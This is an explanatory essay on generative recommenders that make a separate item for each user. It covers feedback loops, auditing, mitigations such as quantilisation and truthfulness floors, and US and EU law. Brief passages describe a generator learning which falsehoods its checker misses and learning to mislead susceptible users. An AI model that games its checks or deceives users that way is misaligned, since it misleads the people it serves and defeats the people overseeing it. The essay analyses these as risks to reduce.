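When thousands of people watch the same false video, some of them may realize it is false. They can say so in the comments, report it or send it to a fact-checker, and the platform can remove it for everyone. A video made for one person has no other viewers to comment on it, and fact-checkers usually won't see it.

Suppose that one viewer in a thousand would recognise a certain falsehood and report it. If 10,000 people see the video, the chance of at least one report is

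1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

If each viewer of a false video has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, a video shown to ten thousand people would receive roughly ten reports. Ten thousand false videos with one viewer each would also receive roughly ten reports in total, but each report would concern a different video, and removing that video would protect nobody else.

People also lose the ability to understand their feeds by comparing them with other people's. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts for conservative Muslim women and concludes that her behaviour must resemble a conservative's. The system may instead have chosen the posts based on her location. She could discover this by asking neighbours who get the same posts, but if the system makes every post for her alone, they have nothing to compare.

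Outside auditors face a similar difficulty. Kapwing could count AI videos on TikTok by opening new accounts, but a new account on a service that generates items for each user would show only what is made for a user with no history. Browser extensions like the one Piccardi and colleagues used would still record what volunteers see, but the volunteers would have to include the people most at risk, and nobody outside the company knows who they are.

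A company that generates its own items can know more about them than a platform knows about its users' uploads. It can store every item along with the instructions that produced it, its reward and the viewer's reaction. It can also check items before anyone sees them. When it finds a mistake, it can search for every other item that came from the same faulty instruction, which is much easier than tracing a rumour that people repeat in their own words.

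So generation could improve scrutiny inside the company while reducing it everywhere else. Internal scrutiny improves only if the company keeps the logs and looks for problems that its own reward does not measure. If it deletes items after they are viewed, an option Wang and colleagues suggested for GeneRec, little may be left to examine. The logs also contain personal information, which gives the company a reason or an excuse not to share them.

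Items made for one person already exist. Meta's test feed generated an article's text each time a reader tapped on it, so two readers might never have seen the same text. Hart still exposed the invented stories, partly because his colleagues had the feed too. It is still a prediction that more falsehoods survive when each item has only one viewer, and Meta's case shows only that outsiders can sometimes find them.

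### Learning from its own output

A system that learns from reactions to its own items has no data on how people would have reacted to items it did not make. Suppose a user clicks 55% of baking videos and 50% of astronomy videos, and the system divides each new batch between the two subjects in proportion to their clicks in the previous batch. The ratio of baking to astronomy then grows by a factor of 0.55 / 0.50 = 1.1 with every batch. If the two subjects start with equal shares, baking makes up 81% of the videos after 15 batches and 95% after 30, although the user likes both subjects almost equally.

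A recommender that only ranks existing videos can drift in the same way, but it eventually runs out of good baking videos and the click rate falls, whereas a generator can keep making them.

Boredom works against this. In the user study *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), many participants said that repetitive content tired or annoyed them, and some deliberately tried to make their feeds more varied. If boredom reduced the click rate for baking to 50% once baking filled two thirds of the feed, baking's share would stop growing there.

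*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated the loop with Amazon products. A language model played about 5,000 shoppers for office products and 19,000 for toys. In each of 15 cycles, every shopper chose one of five recommended products, and the recommender then retrained on the choices. The researchers compared TIGER and a version of OneRec, which use generative retrieval, with two older systems that score each product separately.

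The range of product categories each shopper saw shrank in most cases, but generally more slowly with generative retrieval. For office products, the average overlap between different shoppers' lists at the end was 6% and 11% for the two generative systems, compared with 14% and 22% for the older ones. For toys, one generative system, TIGER, had the lowest overlap, at 1.4%, but the other, OneRec, had the highest, at 5.7%. The codes that the generative systems produced also became less varied. The shoppers had to choose something every time, so they could not leave out of boredom.

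*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes earlier findings that recommenders can widen what individuals explore while concentrating demand on fewer items overall. Those systems only selected existing products. In a feed where everyone gets their own videos, the overlap between users would be zero even if all the videos followed the same formula, so researchers would have to compare what the videos contain. They would need to do this for each person and for the whole platform, because individual and overall diversity can move in opposite directions.

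Errors can also persist in a feedback loop. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) tested three recommenders in which a language model wrote user profiles, invented extra interactions for little-known items, or recommended items directly. They ran each for five cycles and counted every recommendation as something the user had consumed.

The profiles were often wrong. Among film viewers whose occupations were on record, the model predicted the wrong occupation 93% of the time, and it labelled many people "film critic", a job that does not appear in the data. The error rate stayed above 93% through all five cycles without increasing, but the bias towards popular items grew.

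The system that recommended films directly came to rely on its own past output. For 86% to 92% of users, the item in their history with the highest attention weight was one of the model's earlier recommendations. The distance between two groups of users in the model's embeddings grew from 3.73 to 9.29, though the groups had watched nearly the same genres. The system's recall, the share of people's actual later choices that it recommended, fell by up to 6.19%.

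Real behaviour helped correct the system. When Park and colleagues replaced half of the recommendations in the record with people's actual choices, recall rose by 23.74% over the five cycles. The share of users for whom an earlier recommendation dominated fell to between 45% and 65%. They describe the version without real choices as a stress test, and a deployed system would normally fall somewhere in between.

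EchoTrace also covers only existing items. When items are generated, a wrong profile could shape the content itself. Someone mislabelled as a film critic would get videos made for film critics, and if they watched a few out of curiosity, they would seem to confirm the label. No published experiment has followed real users of a generated feed through repeated rounds of training. The nearest evidence on variety is Xu and colleagues' simulated test of ads inserted into videos. Adding personal data once sharply reduced variety, but the test had no feedback loop.

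### What people could gain

Generating missing items can also help people whom existing catalogues serve badly. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025), a survey of the field, makes the same point but warns that personalised content may reinforce people's existing preferences. Claims about the benefits need as much caution as claims about the harms, because the live tests of generated items measured clicks, conversions and revenue, not whether people found something they couldn't find before.

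Learning is the clearest case, since a good teacher also leads people from A to D. A pupil may understand halves and quarters but be unable to add 1/3 and 1/4. A catalogue contains lessons for the average class, while a generator could make the two or three exercises this pupil needs to get from the first to the second, with examples from a sport they like. Unlike the beekeeper, the pupil knows the goal and can usually say whether they want to reach it. A test can also show whether they have reached it, so the system does not have to be judged by engagement, which might lead it to keep the lessons easy and pleasant.

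Much of the benefit for speakers of minority languages and people with disabilities can come from adapting existing items. A system can translate an English sewing machine tutorial for a Welsh speaker, caption it for a deaf viewer, add a spoken description for a blind one, or simplify the text for someone with a learning disability. The original remains public, so other people can still check its claims, and the system can aim for a faithful version without learning what keeps anyone watching. The main risk is poor quality. A model may make more mistakes in a language with little training text, and readers of that language may have few other sources in it for comparison.

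Rare interests are a harder case because the useful item may have no original. For someone restoring a little-known make of 1950s radio, a recommender might generate the only video that explains how to replace a certain part. A correct video would save a weekend of guesswork, but a mistake could ruin the radio or give its owner an electric shock, and the few people who would notice the mistake may never see the video. A platform could add the video to its public catalogue, where one enthusiast's correction would help all the others.

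## How can generated items be limited, and who is responsible for them?

A company could refuse to generate a faulty video about repairing a radio, warn the radio's owner when showing it, or keep records that let someone find the mistake later. If the owner follows the video and gets an electric shock, a court may have to decide whether the company is liable, since its own system generated the video and no user uploaded it.

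### Refusing to make an item

A platform with its own video generator can refuse a request before the video exists, whereas a platform that hosts other people's videos can only check them afterwards. OpenAI called this refusal the first layer of defence in its rules for the Sora feed. Software then scanned the finished videos, and staff reviewed users' reports and looked for anything the software had missed. Besides sexual and violent content, OpenAI could keep out of the feed videos that promoted unhealthy diets, criticised people's appearance or showed dangerous challenges that minors might copy. It could also exclude low-quality "engagement bait", which a generator trained on engagement might well produce in large amounts.

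Filters work best against content that someone has thought to list. OpenAI restricted videos of dead celebrities only after their families and a union protested. The feed's list also did not include false content as such, though OpenAI's general usage policies applied and may have covered some of it. A filter that judges each video separately would probably pass every video on the path from beekeeping to the small political party.

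### Changing what the generator learns

A company can also keep engagement data away from the generator. It can still rank items by clicks but train the generator only on other criteria, such as picture quality or faithfulness to a source. The generator then can't learn from viewing data that false crime stories keep people watching. In Meta's test of AdLlama, this rule would have prevented a 6.7% increase in advertisers' click rate.

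Engagement can still influence the output in other ways. If the generator makes 1,000 versions of a video and the ranker picks the one with the highest predicted watch time, the company is optimising for watch time without training the generator. Employees do the same more slowly when they rewrite the generator's prompts after looking at last month's figures.

Companies that do train on engagement usually penalise the generator for drifting from a reference model. With a penalty of strength β, training moves the generator towards

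p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the probability that the reference model produces item y, r(y) is the item's reward, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If β is 0.5, an extra point of reward multiplies an item's relative probability by e², or about 7.4. An extra 20 points, the size of the rare scoring errors in the earlier example, multiplies it by about 2 × 10¹⁷. The penalty therefore restrains a generator when the reward model is slightly wrong, but may not when it is enormously wrong. It also leaves the reference model's own faults in place, such as a habit of writing clickbait.

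In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, which limits how much more likely any item can become. The system draws many candidates from a source that people consider acceptable, such as the generator before engagement training. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the best fraction, q, instead of taking the top scorer. No item can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original source, so for any kind of harm,

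expected harm ≤ (1/q) · expected harm from the original source

This holds even if nobody can measure the harm. In the earlier example, where the scoring model overrated about ten of a million candidates by 20 points, the top scorer had an expected value of 1.1. If the system instead picks at random from the top 1%, it has only a 0.1% chance of choosing an overrated item, and the expected value rises to about 1.9. If there were no overrated items, though, picking at random would do worse than choosing the top scorer, which would be worth 3.4.

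The guarantee is weak if the original source is bad. If one candidate in 10,000 is a harmful false story, up to one in 100 of the chosen items could be harmful false stories, or up to four a day for someone who sees 400 videos a day. Retraining the generator on the chosen items and repeating the procedure raises the limit from 100 times the original harm to 10,000 times. No published experiment has tested quantilisation in a generated feed.

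A company could also set a minimum for truthfulness, just as Kuaishou's reward sets minimums for quality and for matching the predicted interest. When accuracy is only one term in a sum, extra clicks can make up for a false claim. Discarding every item below the minimum prevents this. A minimum is most practical for headlines and ads, because a checking program can compare them with the article or the product description. But a generator trained to satisfy the checker may learn which falsehoods the checker misses. The company can detect this by having people, or a second checker not used in training, examine a sample of the items that passed.

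A minimum standard for viewers' welfare is harder to set because there is no source to compare an item with. The company could ask a random sample of viewers the next day whether they were glad to have seen a video, and train a model to predict their answers. This method would identify videos that people regret watching, but not false stories that they still believe.

### Labels, switches and written instructions

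Labels show people how an item was made but don't change the item itself. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that TikTok has tagged more than 3 billion videos using creators' disclosures, detection software and invisible watermarks. Meta labels posts on Facebook and Instagram when it detects standard markers or users declare that they used AI. Google has warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people.

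An AI label does not show whether an item is true, and in a feed where AI made everything, it doesn't distinguish one item from another. Čejková (2026), in *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, describes a fake television report on Facebook in which a well-known Czech cardiologist, supposedly just before his death, recommended a miracle cure. She found that in July 2024 Meta took manipulated media off its list of misinformation to remove and put it on its list of content to label. Čejková argues that labelling leaves users to check the facts themselves, though their attention and media literacy vary. A fact-checking organisation flagged the cardiologist video, but probably none would flag a video made for one person.

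A platform can also let people switch off generated items, as Deezer began to do for AI music in October 2026. This requires reliable detection of generated uploads, but not of items the platform made itself. It is less clear how the setting should handle a human-written article with an AI-written headline. The setting could simply restore the original headline, but only if the platform counts the headline as a generated item.

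Facebook introduced written controls in October 2026. *Tired of AI slop?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that users can list topics in a section called "Your algorithm" and describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of. A language model interprets requests, such as for more smartphone reviews but fewer promotional videos, and the feed can change within the same session. People can therefore ask for less of something they keep clicking on, whereas a system that learns only from clicks would show them more of it. But Facebook's ranking system combines the instructions with its other signals and still determines what appears. The controls also depend on users noticing a problem, and someone who believes a false story has no reason to ask for fewer like it.

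### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Any such measure also changes the data the system learns from. The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* shows how this can go wrong. In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform recorded 28 celebrities telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the recommender raised the scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of users, until each user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

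About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the second group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the platform stopped raising the clips' scores, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The difference in total use disappeared after about six weeks.

The researchers conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos and learned this from those users' responses to the reminders. In the following weeks, it recommended more videos about celebrities, games and sport to the first group, and fewer about books and current affairs. The reminders could simply have advertised the celebrities, but that alone would not explain why the recommendations changed after the campaign. The researchers inferred this learning from users' records because they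 could not observe it inside the model.

A reminder also raised late-night use by an estimated 93% among people who saw one only because of the campaign. This figure is probably too high, because it compares the increase with average late-night use across all users, about a third of whom did not open the app at night that week.

The platform only ranked existing videos, but a generator that learned from responses could make the same mistake and then produce more of whatever had kept people awake. A company can reduce this risk by leaving responses to its warnings out of the training data. It should also keep measuring for weeks after the change, because a short test would miss what the system learns later.

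### What outsiders can check

A company's log of generated items is useful to outsiders only if they can trust it. Each day, the company could publish a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. An auditor who later received the log could confirm that nobody had edited it since that day, and the public would not see anyone's personal items. The fingerprint can't show whether the company logged every item, but auditors can partly test this by asking volunteers to save what they see and looking for those items in the log.

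Auditors can also open test accounts, give two of them the same history except for one trait, and compare the results. This can require far fewer items than random sampling. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible to deception and that the generator misleads only those users, in 2% of their items. To have a 95% chance of finding a misleading item, an auditor who successfully imitates a susceptible user needs about 150 items, while one who samples items from all users at random needs about 7,500.

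But the auditor has to guess what makes a user susceptible, and a new account lacks the years of behaviour that might reveal it. The platform may also recognise the test account and treat it differently. The auditor also needs more than one comparison, because a generator can give the same user a different item each time, as Meta's news feed did when Hart tapped the same card twice.

### Does American law protect a platform that writes its own items?

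Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected American platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The law defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, so the protection doesn't seem to cover items that a platform generates itself.

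Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects even ranking, as Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* explains. The Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia, and the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, treat recommending a user's post as part of publishing it, so they consider it protected. The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, ruled in 2024 that TikTok could be liable for recommending a video of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The Supreme Court had recently treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment protects. The Third Circuit reasoned that the selection must then also be the platform's own speech under Section 230.

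Platforms still rely on the First Amendment and Section 230. In November, Meta, TikTok and Google invoked both against a California ban on personalised feeds for children under 16 (Field, 2026, *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*). The same month, New York's highest court ruled that Meta, Google and others need not face claims over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo in 2022 (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta, Google Beat Liability Claims Over NY Mass Shooting*).

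Two rulings by one federal judge in California show that a platform's liability can depend on whether it helped create an item or only recommended it. Both rulings, issued on March 24, 2026, concerned fraudulent investment ads on Meta's platforms. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, Section 230 barred the victims' claim that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text and made some of the images. The judge let that case continue because, if this was true, Meta had helped create the fraud. In his example, a scammer asks for an ad promising huge weekly returns, and the tool adds its own lines, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

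National Law Review's *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* objects that the tool works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers and is therefore as neutral as an algorithm that amplifies ads. This argument is stronger when a user requests the item, as in Sora and Vibes. It is hard to apply to Meta's "For You" test, where the company chose the subject, wrote the headline and supplied the hidden prompt. AI-written headlines in Google Discover fall in between because a publisher supplies the article but Google's model writes the misleading words.

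A platform can lose the protection of Section 230 without having to pay anyone, as happened in *Bouck*. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the victims' case in June. They had argued that Meta's own false statements led them to buy shares, which made their claim a securities case, and federal law did not let them bring it under state law.

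Other claims have got further. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over false accusations of sexual assault that he says its Bard chatbot made about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The judge relied on ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later. Platforms in the Ninth Circuit also have a new reason to settle. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) explains that since August, a platform whose Section 230 defence fails there must go through the rest of the case before it can appeal.

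Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* says courts still have to settle whether Section 230 protects generative features. Congress could settle the question first by ending Section 230. Marcus, in *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*, mentions a bipartisan Senate bill that would do this, but gives it little chance of passing.

Without Section 230, a user still needs a legal claim. A false story about a real person can be defamation, and bad repair instructions might count as negligence. But a false crime story that names nobody, or a feed that gradually changes what someone wants, may give no one grounds to sue.

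### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties in advance. Article 50, on transparency, has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies whose generators were already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes, so all of its duties now apply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the main ones:

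| What the company does | What it must do under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Supplies a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-made |
| Uses AI to make a realistic image, recording or video that could pass as authentic (a "deepfake") | Tell people, at the latest when they first see or hear it |
| Publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Label it, unless a person or an editor has checked its substance and someone also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it |
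| Only distributes AI content that other people made | Nothing |

A company that builds a generator and uses it to fill its own feed has both the supplier's and the user's duties, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). So the AI Act also treats a platform that makes items differently from one that only shows them. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

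These rules would cover many generated videos, because the definition of a deepfake also includes invented people and places that could plausibly exist. A realistic ad with an invented mother in an invented kitchen could therefore need a visible label. The rules are harder to apply to text made for one reader. An article that an app writes when someone taps a card may not count as published to inform the public, in which case only the invisible mark would be compulsory.

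Article 50 does not require an item to be true or good for the user. Article 5 of the same Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This ban could apply to a generator that learned to mislead its most susceptible users, but someone would have to find the misleading items and show the harm.

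Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms other than small companies to explain the main criteria their recommenders use and any options for changing them. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. That feed could still include generated items, though not ones tailored to a user's profile. These rules don't give users a right to switch off generated items.

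The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their recommenders pose to society, undergo yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. They must keep each ad in a public archive until a year after it last appeared, and this would include generated ads shown to only a few people. There is no similar archive for other generated items.

All of these duties apply to "online platforms", which the Digital Services Act defines as services that store and spread information at their users' request. Facebook would remain one if it added generated items to its feed. An app that generated every item without users asking for it might not be one. The duties on recommenders might then not apply to it, but it would also lose the Act's protection from liability, which covers only information that users provide.
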